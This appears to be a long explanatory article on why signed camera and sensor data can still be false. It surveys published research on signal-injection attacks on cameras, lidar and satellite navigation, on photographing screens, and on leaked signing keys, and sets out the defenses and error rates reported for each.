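There is a better argument for Reference Image than the absence of known attacks. Taking over the phone's operating system, which was enough to defeat the Pixel, should not be enough to make Apple's sensor sign false pixels. Before Apple announced the system, Buchanan predicted that Apple's control over both hardware and software would give it a significant advantage. He suspected that the easiest attacks would then be optical, such as photographing a screen. Apple's paper doesn't specify whether its neural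 network checks for photos of screens.

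## What does a signature prove when the sensor itself is deceived?

Even a signature made inside the sensor chip doesn't protect the step where light, sound or motion becomes an electrical signal. Analog Devices promises in its *Data Provenance SDK Evaluation Program* that built-in signatures make sensor data "reliable for critical applications". That claim is fair for tampering between the sensor and the user, but not for a false signal that someone feeds to the sensor.

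### The limit as an equation

The device signs the reading m = T(x + e), where x is the true quantity, e is the energy an attacker adds, and T is the sensor's response, which turns a physical input into a number.

Suppose a thermometer in a vaccine refrigerator rounds to the nearest degree. It gives m = 5 if the refrigerator is at 5 °C and nobody interferes, but also if the refrigerator has warmed to 12 °C and interference lowers the reading by 7 degrees. The signature check passes whatever the value of e, and the two signed records could be identical to the last bit, so nobody can tell from the record alone whether the vaccine has spoiled.

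*Taxonomy and challenges of out-of-band signal injection attacks and defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) describes the conversion from a physical quantity to an electrical one as "a process that fundamentally cannot be authenticated". This seems right for a sensor that only receives, such as a camera or microphone. It is a little too strong for a sensor that sends out its own signal, which can mark the signal and look for the mark in the echo.

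*A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security* (Yan, Shin and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller version of the equation. It treats a sensor as a chain of parts, typically a transducer that produces a voltage, an amplifier, a filter and a converter that turns the voltage into numbers. Each part processes whatever the previous one passes on without checking it, and an attacker can add energy at any of them. Even a wire between two parts can pick up radio waves like an antenna.

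The parts also distort signals outside their normal range. An amplifier cuts off the peaks of a signal that is too strong. A converter that takes readings too slowly can record a fast vibration as a slow movement, or as none at all, just as a wheel that turns 24 times a second appears to stand still on film shot at 24 frames a second. These faults can make a sensor report a false value in response to energy it isn't supposed to measure.

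An attacker could also change T. *SenTrojan* (2026) hid small analog circuits in sensors, as a dishonest supplier might, and later activated them with external signals. It tested the idea on 14 sensors that work on six physical principles. A sensor like this could hold a genuine key and certificate, and every false reading would carry a valid signature.

### Cameras, motion sensors and microphones

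Electromagnetic interference can change a picture without sending any light into the lens. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it produced bands of false colour in raw images without triggering the usual digital integrity checks, and caused object-detection models to make significant errors. The range is very short, however. In laboratory tests reported in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the interference had no visible effect from 20 centimetres away. The attack is therefore a bigger worry for a fixed camera that strangers can approach than for one on a passing car.

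Whether a signature catches interference also depends on where the interference enters. In the 2026 tests, it entered through the cable between the sensor and the processor. If the sensor had signed its output, the damaged rows would have failed the signature check. Data corrupted by interference that reaches the sensor's circuits before they produce numbers would still pass.

Many motion sensors contain a tiny mass on springs, and sound at the right pitch can shake the mass and make the sensor give a false reading. Researchers used sound to disrupt drones in 2015 and to steer a toy car through a phone's accelerometer in 2017. *Siren Song* (2025) extends the work to virtual-reality headsets and models the measured acceleration as the true acceleration plus an acoustic term, much like x + e.

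In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to attack a drone that films and follows a person. The drone's camera sits on a gimbal, a motorised mount that holds it steady. When sound disturbs the gimbal's gyroscope, the motors correct for a movement that never happened, and the camera swings away. In 105 of 110 physical trials, the tracking software lost its target or began following somebody else. But 100 of those trials took place on a bench. The other ten used a hovering drone with the sound source already attached to it, and the attack succeeded in eight. The researchers also tested scenes with no bystanders.

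If the drone's camera had signed its video, the signature would have been valid and the picture accurate, even though the camera was pointing at the wrong person. The false reading came from a different sensor, which the video's signature wouldn't have covered.

Microphones can respond to light. In *Light Commands* (2020), researchers varied the brightness of a laser in the pattern of a sound, and the microphone registered it as that sound. A voice assistant could therefore receive a command that nobody spoke, and a recorder could sign it. Later papers give different ranges for the attack. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023), which looks for traces that the laser leaves in the recording, gives a range of up to 100 metres. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey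 of sensor attacks, gives 25 metres and adds that long-range attacks usually need a fixed mount to keep the beam on the microphone.

### Genuine satellite messages, false positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the satellites' messages about their orbits and clocks, and from the time each signal takes to arrive. Galileo, the European system, lets receivers authenticate the messages. A satellite broadcasts each message with a check value computed from a secret key, then publishes the key a little later. A forger can't compute the check value before the key is published, but the receiver can verify it afterward.

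Galileo's authentication doesn't protect a signal's arrival time. If someone records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it, the message still passes its check, but it arrives late. A delay of one microsecond makes the satellite seem about 300 metres farther away, because radio waves travel that far in that time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* that many recent attacks on Galileo's authentication exploit this gap. A camera deceived this way would sign a false location, so an insurer can't rely on the signature alone to show where a driver photographed a dent.

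The receiver's clock is another weak point. Anyone can compute valid check values once the key becomes public, so a receiver with the wrong time might accept a message forged after the key's release. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) proposes three attacks of this general kind, including one against receivers that compare two frequency bands.

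Galileo's planned remedy is to encrypt part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance. The receiver stores a short recording of that part, waits for the key, and checks that the expected pattern arrived at the expected moment. Wang and colleagues built a simulator in which a receiver verified both the messages and the distance signal, but the real service is still in development. The check also comes after the measurement, so a vehicle may act on the position before it is verified.

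### Lidar at road speed

A lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes. An echo that returns after 267 nanoseconds has travelled 80 metres, so the object is 40 metres away. The basic design can't distinguish its own echo from other laser light that arrives in the same period. An attacker can therefore add false objects to the data, or drown out real echoes so that an object disappears from it.

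Earlier tests of these attacks reached at most 15 metres and used vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h, which made them easy to dismiss. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on a car travelling at 60 km/h from up to 110 metres away. The object-removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, its braking distance at that speed. A second version, used against lidars that mark their pulses, succeeded 100% of the time until the car was 40 metres away.

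Sato and colleagues also ran a removal test on a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system, at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road. The vehicle failed to detect a car-sized obstacle and drove into it. The fast test showed that an attacker can blind a lidar at road speed, but only this slow test showed that driving software can crash a vehicle as a result. A vehicle that also relied on cameras and radar might have stopped.

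Vehicles also use lidar to find their own position, by matching their surroundings from one scan to the next. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) misled this process in city streets and indoor spaces, where earlier attacks had often failed because there were many distinctive features.

### Objects that mislead the model

Yan and colleagues exclude attacks that change the thing being measured, such as adding melamine to milk. Melamine is rich in nitrogen, which laboratories have used to estimate protein. The instrument measures the nitrogen correctly, so in the equation e is zero and m is accurate, but anyone who reads the result as protein is wrong.

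The stop sign with a sticker on it is a similar case. Every pixel is authentic, but the model misreads the sign or fails to detect it. Laboratory results with these attacks don't transfer reliably to commercial products. A summary on daily.dev describes a study of commercial traffic-sign readers in which some published attacks worked every time against a particular function, but the results did not generalise. One important factor was that the commercial systems store the locations of signs they detect, so briefly hiding a detected sign from the camera may have no effect.

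Flat mirrors can deceive lidar without any electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used them to create phantom obstacles and hide real ones, which caused hazardous driving in tests with Autoware. Because a mirror returns the lidar's own light, a lidar that checks whether an echo is its own would presumably accept it.

### Shielding and filtering

Yan and colleagues divide defenses into detection, which only raises an alarm, and prevention, which aims to keep the reading correct during an attack. Prevention can mean improving a part of the sensor, adding a new part, or combining several sensors.

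Metal shielding weakens radio waves, damping material weakens sound, and filters remove frequencies that the sensor doesn't need. A barrier can greatly shorten the range of interference. *Ghost Talk*, a 2013 paper, reports that interference affected implantable heart devices from one to two metres away in open air, but only from about 5 centimetres away when the devices were in salt water, which imitated the human body.

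Shielding is least useful when the attack reaches the sensor the same way the measurement does. A camera has to let in light, and a lidar has to let in laser echoes. Filters have a similar limit because they only partly suppress frequencies close to the ones they let through.

Standard compatibility tests don't show that a sensor can resist deliberate interference either, since engineers designed them for accidental interference. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) found that deliberate interference could make lidars malfunction despite strict testing.

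### Looking for interference in covered pixels

Many image sensors have a few columns of permanently covered pixels, which cameras use to measure background electrical noise. The scene can't affect these pixels, so a sudden change in them suggests interference. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that looks for such changes and tested it on four sensor models. With the alarm threshold set so that false alarms and missed attacks were equally common, each error rate was between about 1% and 4%, depending on the sensor.

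An attacker who wants to change a large part of the picture has to disturb many rows, which makes detection easier. If each disturbed row independently had a 90% chance of going undetected, changes to 50 rows would all go undetected about once in 200 attempts.

False alarms are a more practical difficulty. At a rate of 1%, a camera running at 30 frames a second would produce one about every three seconds. An operator could wait for three suspicious frames in a row, which would reduce this to two or three a day if the errors were independent. Real noise probably comes in bursts, so the true figure could be higher.

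Most commercial sensors don't give users access to the covered pixels, so the researchers had to imitate them by masking ordinary ones. A manufacturer could solve this by including the covered pixels in the raw data that the sensor signs. A checker could then look for interference months later, in a record that nobody could have altered without detection.

### Probing with marked pulses

A sensor that sends out its own signal can check whether what it receives is an echo of that signal. It can stop transmitting at random moments, and anything that arrives during the silence must come from somewhere else. Some commercial lidars instead send pairs of pulses with a random gap and accept only echoes with the same gap. Sato and colleagues got past this protection with a rapid stream of false pulses, which can contain the right gap by chance.

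Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, vary the relative strength of the two pulses as well. If the lidar sends a pair with a gap Δt and a strength ratio r, it accepts a received pair only when

|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε,

where Δt′ and r′ are the measured values, and τ and ε are the permitted errors. The ratio should survive the journey because both pulses follow the same path and lose the same share of their strength. Pulses that leave at 5 to 3 return at 5 to 3, however faint they are.

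In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the attack ruined every measurement without this protection. With it, 73% of the measurements survived and the pedestrian reappeared in the data. The result is promising, but this is not yet a working defense. The researchers scanned the scene twice, indoors, and applied the strength check to the recorded data afterwards. They tried only one type of attack, and they say an attack that relays the lidar's own pulses would require other defenses.

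### Comparing independent sensors

A vehicle usually has several ways to measure the same thing, and deceiving all of them at once is harder than deceiving one. Nagata and colleagues compare the position from lidar with an estimate from the vehicle's motion sensors. They report that the comparison accurately detects lidar spoofing, including their own attack, and reduces the resulting error in position. The method needs no extra hardware, because autonomous systems commonly carry these sensors.

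The protection depends on how the software combines the readings. A common method gives each sensor a weight of 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty. Suppose false satellite signals put a car 10 metres to the left of its true position, with a stated uncertainty of 1 metre, while lidar gives the correct position. If the lidar's uncertainty is 10 centimetres, its weight is 100 times that of the satellite reading, and the combined position is wrong by about 10 centimetres. In heavy rain the lidar's uncertainty might rise to 3 metres. Its weight would then be only 1/9 that of the satellite reading, and the combined position would be wrong by 9 metres.

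Xiao and colleagues describe published attacks that exploit this weakness by targeting whichever sensor dominates the result. They add that interference through a shared power supply can reach every sensor at once. Two identical sensors therefore protect less well than two that work on different principles. Comparing the readings before combining them is also safer, because a 10-metre disagreement then raises an alarm instead of being averaged out.

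If each sensor signs its readings along with the time, an intruder in the vehicle's computer can't alter one sensor's readings to match another's. After a crash, investigators could compare the original readings, even if the software had missed the mismatch between them.

### Checking for physical consistency

Software can also test whether the data describes a physically possible scene. For example, a real car blocks laser light and leaves an area with no echoes behind it, which may be missing if an attacker has built a phantom car from false points. Other checks detect objects that jump between frames, or compare a drone's measured motion with the motion its controls should have produced.

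These checks have trouble with objects that disappear. Nonaka and colleagues note that such detectors can flag an attack but can't restore an echo that false pulses have replaced. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), false points are also statistically indistinguishable from real ones once the lidar has reduced its signal to a set of points. The researchers propose rebuilding the scene from the full waveform, the complete received signal. An operator who expects disputes about lidar data therefore has a reason to keep and sign the waveform as well as the points, although it takes far more storage.

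Software designed to tolerate natural disturbances may not cope with deliberate ones. In Li and colleagues' simulations, a tracker that compensates for camera movement followed the wrong target more often than a simpler one. The tracker's confidence stayed about the same after it switched targets, so an alarm based on low confidence would not have gone off. Raising the frame rate from 30 to 60 frames a second helped, because the camera moved less between frames.

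None of these tests would flag the sticker on the stop sign, because the sticker is a real object that obeys the laws of optics. Checking the model's output against a map that shows a stop sign at that corner could reveal the mistake, but it would also raise a false alarm if the city had removed the sign since the map was made.

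## Can a camera tell a real scene from a picture of a screen?

A forger can get a genuine signature on a false picture by showing the picture on a good television and photographing the screen with a signing camera. This requires no laser or altered phone. The photograph is called a recapture, and it exploits the analog hole, the gap left when someone shows or plays false content to a genuine sensor.

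The term "analog hole" comes from copy protection. A studio can encrypt a film all the way from the disc to the screen, but viewers have to see and hear it, so a camera and microphone can record it. By 2002 Hollywood's trade association was urging the US Congress to plug the "analog hole". A bill introduced in 2005 would have required devices that digitise analog video to obey copying restrictions embedded in the signal, but it never became law.

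The same problem affects phones. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dating app can block screenshots of a private picture but can't stop someone from photographing the screen with a second phone. *Through the Lens* (2025) reports that people also film their screens because copy protection often disables screen recording.

Anyone can photograph a fake on a screen and get a genuine provenance signature. *RealSeal* (Radharapu and Krishna, 2024) calls this the "analog hole", a term also used for the way people get around copy protection by recording a genuine work from a screen.

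### Why better signatures don't help

Suppose the driver with the small dent photographs a television that shows a generated picture of a wrecked car. Nothing interferes with the sensor, so e is zero in the equation m = T(x + e), and the sensor correctly measures x, the light from the television. A longer key wouldn't help, because the driver hasn't forged the signature. Signing inside the sensor wouldn't help either, because it protects the photo from the rest of the phone, and the wrecked car was fake before the light reached the lens.

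*Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025) assumes a camera that nobody can tamper with, and recapture, which means photographing a fake on a screen, still works. It takes more effort than making a purely digital fake, since someone has to arrange the screen and the camera, but far less skill than breaking into a phone.

Trusted times and locations help only when the picture suggests a different time or place. If the television shows a wrecked car in a plain garage, this morning's timestamp and the driver's home address are both accurate and consistent with the claim.

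The only security claims in C2PA's specifications are that a checker can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). Neither claim covers telling a real scene from a picture of a screen. The paper also says that some of C2PA's advocates have publicly overstated what the standard delivers.

People are poor at spotting recaptures. Liu and colleagues showed 43 adults at their university eight original photographs and eight recaptures from large, high-quality televisions. The participants knew that some pictures were recaptures, yet on average they classified 50.15% correctly, about the same as guessing. They saw the pictures on a 14-inch laptop, which may have hidden fine detail that software could find in the full-size files.

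### Comparing measured depth with apparent depth

A television screen is flat, but a street shown on it appears to have depth. Liu and colleagues built a system called Scoop to detect this mismatch.

1. While the camera takes the picture, a depth sensor sends out light and uses what returns to measure the distance to each part of the scene.
2. The phone stores these measurements in the picture's provenance record.
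3. On the viewer's computer, a neural network estimates depth from the picture alone, much as a person would.
4. Scoop compares the two, surface by surface. If the sensor measured a flat surface where the picture appears to show a street, Scoop highlights that area.

The comparison is necessary because most flat surfaces in photographs are not attempts to deceive. A wall is flat in both the measurement and the estimate, so a photograph of one is not flagged. If a television's frame is visible, the network usually estimates a flat screen too, so the two again agree, but the viewer can also see that it is a screen.

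The researchers tested Scoop on 78 recapture scenarios, which used three televisions, a projector and life-size cardboard cutouts, and on 44 ordinary scenes. Scoop detected 94.8% of the recaptures with an iPhone 14 Pro but only 74% with a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, which has a different type of depth sensor. A claim that a camera "checks depth" is therefore weak evidence that it detects recaptures reliably, unless that model has been tested.

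The Samsung version also raised false alarms on 17.8% of ordinary scenes. The paper gives the iPhone's rate as 0.02%, which can't be right, because one false alarm among 44 scenes would be more than 2%. The figure is probably the fraction 0.02 mislabeled as a percentage. On the 16 photographs from the user study, the iPhone version caught all eight recaptures but wrongly flagged one of the eight originals.

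Scoop is also slow. Analysing an iPhone picture took 69 seconds on average, so one computer would need about 80 days to analyse 100,000 pictures. With coarser depth data, the analysis took about three seconds, but detection fell to 90.9% and false alarms rose to 17.8%.

An editing program that crops the picture must also crop the depth data to match. Liu and colleagues would let editing programs delete depth readings but never add any, so an object pasted into the picture would have no depth readings.

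The phones' depth sensors had a range of about eight metres, which covers most indoor recaptures. A more serious limit for many AI systems is that the method can't help when the real subject is flat. A signed contract is as flat as a doctored one on a screen, and so are identity documents and, up close, stop signs. Scoop might flag a screen that shows a whole street, but it wouldn't flag a close-up picture of a sign, because a real sign is flat too.

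### What Sony claims for its depth check

Sony records the picture and the depth data through the same lens. According to Alpha Universe, Sony's photography site, the image sensor captures the depth data, which then becomes part of the signed record. Digital Camera World's *Real cameras can actually fight AI fakes using autofocus* links the depth data to the autofocus system. Autofocus sensors commonly compare light from opposite sides of the lens. An out-of-focus point appears in slightly different positions in the two views, and the shift indicates how far the point is from the plane in focus.

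Using one lens keeps the picture and the depth data aligned. The Samsung phone in the Scoop tests had separate sensors, which the researchers had to align by hand, less precisely than Apple does in the factory. But these shifts change very little between distant objects, so Sony's method presumably works better at close range.

Sony says the check can verify that a camera photographed a real, three-dimensional subject. When it announced the video version for news organisations, Sony called it "highly accurate" but gave no error rate with the claim. An insurer would need to know how often the check misses a screen and how often it rejects an honest photograph.

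Not every Sony camera supports the check, and Sony acknowledges that a signature alone can't confirm authenticity. In a footnote on the Camera Verify page, Sony adds that the service verifies how a photo was made, not whether claims about what it shows are true. Sony's example of a successful check is a real subject in front of the camera.

### Does Apple check for screens?

Apple's public description of Reference Image doesn't settle whether a camera can tell a real scene from a picture of a screen. An iPhone photograph of a television would look like genuine sensor output to Apple's neural network, because it did come from the sensor. Gregory pointed out that Apple's paper leaves the question open, and adds that specialist capture apps have checked for screens for some time. InfoQ reports that developers online also raised the problem of photographed screens.

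Apple promises that a reference image is a genuine photograph taken by an iPhone's sensor within a known period. A photograph of a screen fits that description. Apple may well check for screens and keep the check secret to make it harder to evade, but an operator can't rely on a check that Apple hasn't confirmed. Until Apple confirms one, an insurer should treat a reference image as proof of what reached the sensor and check for screens separately.

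### Traces of screens and prints

Many pictures arrive without depth data, so researchers have also looked for traces of the screen in the picture itself. The best-known trace is moiré, a pattern of bands that appears when two fine grids overlap. If 102 of the screen's pixels fall across every 100 light-sensitive cells in the camera, the two grids move out of alignment and back twice in that distance, which can leave two bands.

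*Domain Generalized Recaptured Screen Image Identification Using SWIN Transformer* (Mehta, Sagar and Kumari, 2024) lists several other traces. A recapture tends to be blurrier because the picture has passed through a lens twice. It often has more contrast because both the camera and the screen adjust the tones, and it may have a colour tint or unusual noise. None of these is conclusive, since an ordinary photograph can also be blurry or tinted. Sood and colleagues add that newer high-resolution screens leave fainter traces.

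Prints leave different evidence, such as paper texture or ink patterns. Vinogradov (2026), in *Receipt Replay OOD*, considers printed copies of identity documents harder to study than copies shown on screens. Genuine documents may be made of plastic or secure paper and produced by methods ranging from inkjet printing to laser engraving, so a detector trained on researchers' imitations may learn the wrong differences.

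Recapturing also makes other checks less reliable. Filming a screen can obscure the traces that deepfake detectors look for, so *Through the Lens* assembled 12,832 videos of deepfakes filmed from four screens.

### Results on unseen screens and cameras

Detectors do very well on pictures that resemble their training data. Mehta and colleagues trained and tested a neural network on each of three public collections in turn, and it classified 94.5% to 99.8% of the pictures correctly.

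They then trained it on two collections at a time and tested it on the third. When the training pictures came from only four screens and the test pictures from a crowdsourced collection with 129 screens and 119 recapturing cameras, accuracy fell to 57%, compared with about 50% for guessing. When the crowdsourced pictures were used in training, accuracy on the remaining collection was 81% or 82%. Variety in training probably helps, but the crowdsourced pictures also had lower resolution, which the researchers partly blame for the poor result.

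Luo, Guo and colleagues (2021) had found a similar problem in *Scale Invariant Domain Generalization Image Recapture Detection*. They trained detectors on three image collections, tested them on a fourth, and averaged the share of missed recaptures with the share of false alarms. Their own method had an average error of 9% to 16% on pictures at their original scale and 15% to 22% when the scale varied more. One older detector's error reached nearly 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

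Vinogradov also changed the subject of the pictures, training three detectors on identity documents and testing them on 497 photographs of shop receipts and 804 recaptures. The score was the percent chance that a detector would rate a random recapture as more suspicious than a random original, so 50 means guessing. All three detectors scored between 87 and 90 on identity documents, but they scored 48, 65 and 82 on receipts. The best one used a network pretrained on a large, general collection of images, while the worst was trained only on the identity documents.

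This makes impressive results from a single test hard to interpret. Sood and colleagues report that their detector missed 0.89% of recaptures in a test with 450 images, but they say the system has been validated only at laboratory scale. An insurer whose customers own thousands of different phones and televisions should expect results closer to those on unseen image collections, and should test a detector on images from its own claims before relying on it.

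### How biometric tests count errors

Companies that sell face and fingerprint checks face the same kind of attack, and the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines how to report the results. It uses two main error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one type that the system accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that the system rejects as attacks.

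A single accuracy figure can hide a weakness that the standard is designed to expose. Suppose a detector misses 2 of 100 phone screens and 30 of 100 paper prints. Overall it misses 16%, but its APCER for prints is 30%, and a forger can choose to use prints. Similarly, Scoop on the Samsung phone caught 74% of recaptures overall but fewer than half in scenes that combined several cutouts or combined real objects with a screen or cutout.

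The two rates also depend on each other, because a stricter threshold catches more attacks but rejects more honest users. Either rate means little alone, since a system that rejects everybody has an APCER of zero.

### Most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if recaptures are rare. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 pictures, of which 100 are recaptures, and its detector catches 95% of recaptures and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary pictures. The detector would flag 95 recaptures and 1,998 ordinary pictures.

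| | Recaptures | Ordinary pictures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Passed | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged pictures, or about 4.5%, are recaptures. If the insurer rejected every flagged claim, it would turn away 21 honest customers for each dishonest one. A person spending two minutes on each flagged picture would need about 70 hours to review them all.

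The detector is still useful because it reduces the share of recaptures from one picture in 1,000 before the check to about one in 20,000 among those that pass. But the result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Sood and colleagues' product comparison lists VeraSnap, a capture app, with more than 96% detection and 5% false alarms. At that false-alarm rate, the insurer would flag almost 5,000 ordinary pictures.

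Running a second detector on the flagged pictures could narrow the list. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would flag about 90 of the 95 recaptures and 40 of the 1,998 ordinary pictures. Nearly 70% of the pictures still flagged would be recaptures, although the insurer would miss ten recaptures instead of five. Two detectors that both look for moiré would probably share many mistakes, so it makes sense for the second to use something else, such as depth.

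Some genuine recaptures are also harmless. A reporter may photograph a screen showing election results, and a customer may send an insurer a photo of a repair estimate displayed on a laptop. The insurer can ask the customer for the original file, and the newspaper may want to publish the reporter's photo with a caption that mentions the screen.

### Heat, sound and motion

Radharapu and Krishna propose combining depth with readings from several other sensors. A real speaker's face is warmer in some places than in others, while a screen showing the speaker may have a nearly uniform temperature. A system could also use a microphone to check whether the sound matches the speaker's lip movements, and motion sensors to check whether nearby objects shift more than distant ones as the camera moves.

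The idea is plausible, but the paper reports no experiments, and most phones have no thermal camera. Liu and colleagues note that the temperature sensors in existing phones have limited resolution for distant objects.

The proposed camera would turn the readings into a realism score, such as 97%, and sign the score together with the picture. Signing the readings themselves would be more useful, because a checker could apply a better detector to them years later. With only a signed score, the checker would be limited to the output of the model the camera had when it took the picture, including any mistakes.

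### Staged scenes

In July 1863, after the battle of Gettysburg, the photographer Alexander Gardner and his assistants moved a dead soldier's body to a more dramatic spot among some rocks and presented him as a sharpshooter who had died there. A modern camera with a depth check would have correctly signed the photograph, because the rocks, the rifle and the body were all really in front of the lens.

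The driver could do something similar by photographing somebody else's wrecked car of the same model and colour. The car has real depth and a natural temperature, and there is no screen to leave a trace. Radharapu and Krishna acknowledge that their system can't solve the problem of real but staged scenes, which they regard as not mainly technical. That seems right, because the claim is false about whose car it is, and no sensor in the camera measures that.

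The insurer can still look for evidence outside the picture. It could ask for a photograph that includes the car's identification number, compare the damage with the garage's records, or send someone to look at the car.

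## What happens when signing keys or algorithms fail?

A forger who has a camera's private key can sign a generated picture on an ordinary computer, along with location and depth readings made up to match, and the signature check will pass. Keys can leak from a camera or from the authority that certifies it. An advance in mathematics could also let people compute private keys from public ones. In December 2026, US agencies warned of discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use.

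### From the factory to the second-hand shop

A chip in the camera can generate the camera's private key, so that the key never exists anywhere else. Alternatively, a factory computer can generate the key and load it into the camera. Loading keys may be simpler on a production line, but an intruder who gets into the factory computer could copy the key of every camera it has handled.

Next, a certificate authority has to certify the public key. The camera sends that key in a request signed with the matching private key, which shows that it holds the private key. Because anyone can generate a pair of keys, the authority should also confirm that the request comes from a genuine camera, for instance by comparing a serial number with the factory's records. Some makers leave certification until after the sale. Nikon's online service installed certificates on cameras that customers already owned.

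During the camera's working life, the private key stays in protected storage and signs hashes on request. Protecting the key from copying isn't enough if altered software can misuse it, as Buchanan showed with the Pixel. The certificate eventually expires, and the camera then needs a new one to keep signing. A short validity period limits the harm from an unnoticed key theft, but it is inconvenient for a camera that rarely goes online. For example, a photographer with a 90-day certificate will come home from a four-month expedition with an expired one.

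A newspaper that sells a used camera also hands over a signing key that still works. Before the sale, it should ask the maker to revoke the certificate, or at least remove the camera from its own list of accepted devices.

### One key for a million cameras

Suppose a maker sells a million cameras, and each signs 1,000 pictures a year. If all the cameras share one key and one owner extracts it, a year's forgeries could be mixed in with a billion genuine pictures. The maker can't revoke the key without invalidating all of them. If each camera has its own key, the maker can revoke one certificate and put only 1,000 pictures in doubt.

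Separate keys don't make leaks rarer. If each camera has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking its key in a given year, a maker with a million cameras in use should expect about ten leaks a year, and somebody has to notice each one. Until then, a forger can do nearly as much with one camera's key as with a shared key, so separate keys help mainly after a leak is discovered.

How easily a maker can revoke a key also affects how much the key is worth to a thief. The security developer Matthew Garrett estimates in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that extracting a private key from a PC's security chip probably costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. A gang that fakes car insurance claims might pay that for a key shared by a million cameras, because the maker would be very reluctant to revoke it. Paying that much would be a poor investment if the maker could cancel the key after the first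 detected forgery.

Sharing a key among cameras protects privacy because the key doesn't reveal which camera took a picture. Some products compromise by giving the same key to a large batch of devices. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for logging in without passwords, uses batches of at least 100,000 devices for the keys that identify a product's model. With cameras in batches of that size, one leaked key would still put 100 million of the year's pictures in doubt.

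The Pixel 10's one-time keys avoid most of this trade-off. A thief who steals one can forge one more signature, or as many as the checker will accept from the same key. An attacker would therefore gain more by targeting whatever Google's servers check before issuing new certificates.

### How Canon and Nikon lost their keys

Canon and Nikon sold image-authentication systems years before content credentials existed. ElcomSoft, a Russian maker of password-recovery and forensic software, defeated Canon's in 2010 and Nikon's in 2011.

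Canon's cameras could add "original decision data" to each picture, and a separate kit checked whether anyone had changed the picture since. The system used a keyed hash, not a digital signature, so the same secret both made and checked the value. That secret had to be available wherever somebody checked a picture, as well as in the camera. ElcomSoft's Dmitry Sklyarov found that he could recover the secrets from the cameras' memory. In one version of the system, every camera of the same model had the same secret.

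ElcomSoft then published altered pictures that passed Canon's check, including one of an astronaut planting a Soviet flag on the moon. Cameras of the same model shared a secret, so Canon could not have rejected forgeries made with it without also rejecting that model's genuine pictures. ElcomSoft argued that the cameras already on sale could not be fixed, because the weakness lay in how they stored and used the secret.

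Nikon had chosen a better design. Its cameras made RSA signatures, so the checking software needed only the public key. But ElcomSoft extracted the private key from a camera and again produced altered pictures that passed Nikon's own check. ElcomSoft said that the flaw affected every Nikon model with the signing feature, naming nine from the D200 to the D3X, and that Nikon had not responded to its report.

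Nikon's experience shows why a system shouldn't be judged by its algorithm alone. ElcomSoft got the signing key without factoring a large number because the camera protected the key badly. Knowing that a camera "uses RSA" is of little use to a buyer unless the maker also explains where the key is and how many cameras share it.

### A certificate in Leica's name

In late 2023, soon after Leica released the first camera with built-in content credentials, a technology writer made a certificate in the name of "Leica Camera AG". He used it to sign a picture from a Game Boy Camera, a 1990s toy. Adobe's public verification site identified the picture as a Leica photograph and displayed Leica's red logo.

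No key had leaked. The site apparently trusted the name in the certificate without checking who had issued it. A trust list defeats this trick because the writer's certificate traced back only to the writer, not to an authority on the list.

This works only if the software checks the list before it displays a name or logo. People are likely to remember the red dot and miss a small-print warning that the issuer is unknown. A program that passes the name from the certificate to an AI model would make the same mistake unnoticed.

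### Weak keys at a certificate authority

A trust list offers no protection against a forger who has a listed authority's signing key. The forger can certify any number of cameras that never existed, and every certificate will trace back to that approved authority.

Something similar happened on the web in October 2026. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes eight intermediate keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. An intermediate authority stands between a root authority and the sites it certifies. A researcher reported on 17 October that eMudhra had generated the keys with too little randomness, which let anyone forge certificates and impersonate any website. The case involved certificates for websites, not cameras, and Google's account does not connect it to content credentials.

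Too little randomness makes a key easy to guess, however long it is. Suppose a faulty program makes 256-bit keys but chooses among only 2³² (about 4.3 billion) starting values. A computer that tests a million values per second could try them all in about 72 minutes. The same fault on a camera production line could expose every key made there, and the signatures would look normal.

Google responded by adding the eight keys to a block list that Chrome receives automatically, so users didn't have to update or restart the browser. The list identifies the keys themselves, so it also blocks any other certificate for the same key. Newspapers, insurers and platforms check camera signatures with different programs, though, and no single company can push a block to all of them within hours.

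The table compares the consequences of different failures.

| What fails | What a forger can do | What checkers must stop trusting |
|---|---|---|
| One camera's key | Sign pictures as that camera | That camera |
| A key shared by a whole model | Sign pictures as any camera of that model | The model |
| A certificate authority's key | Invent cameras | The authority and every certificate under it |
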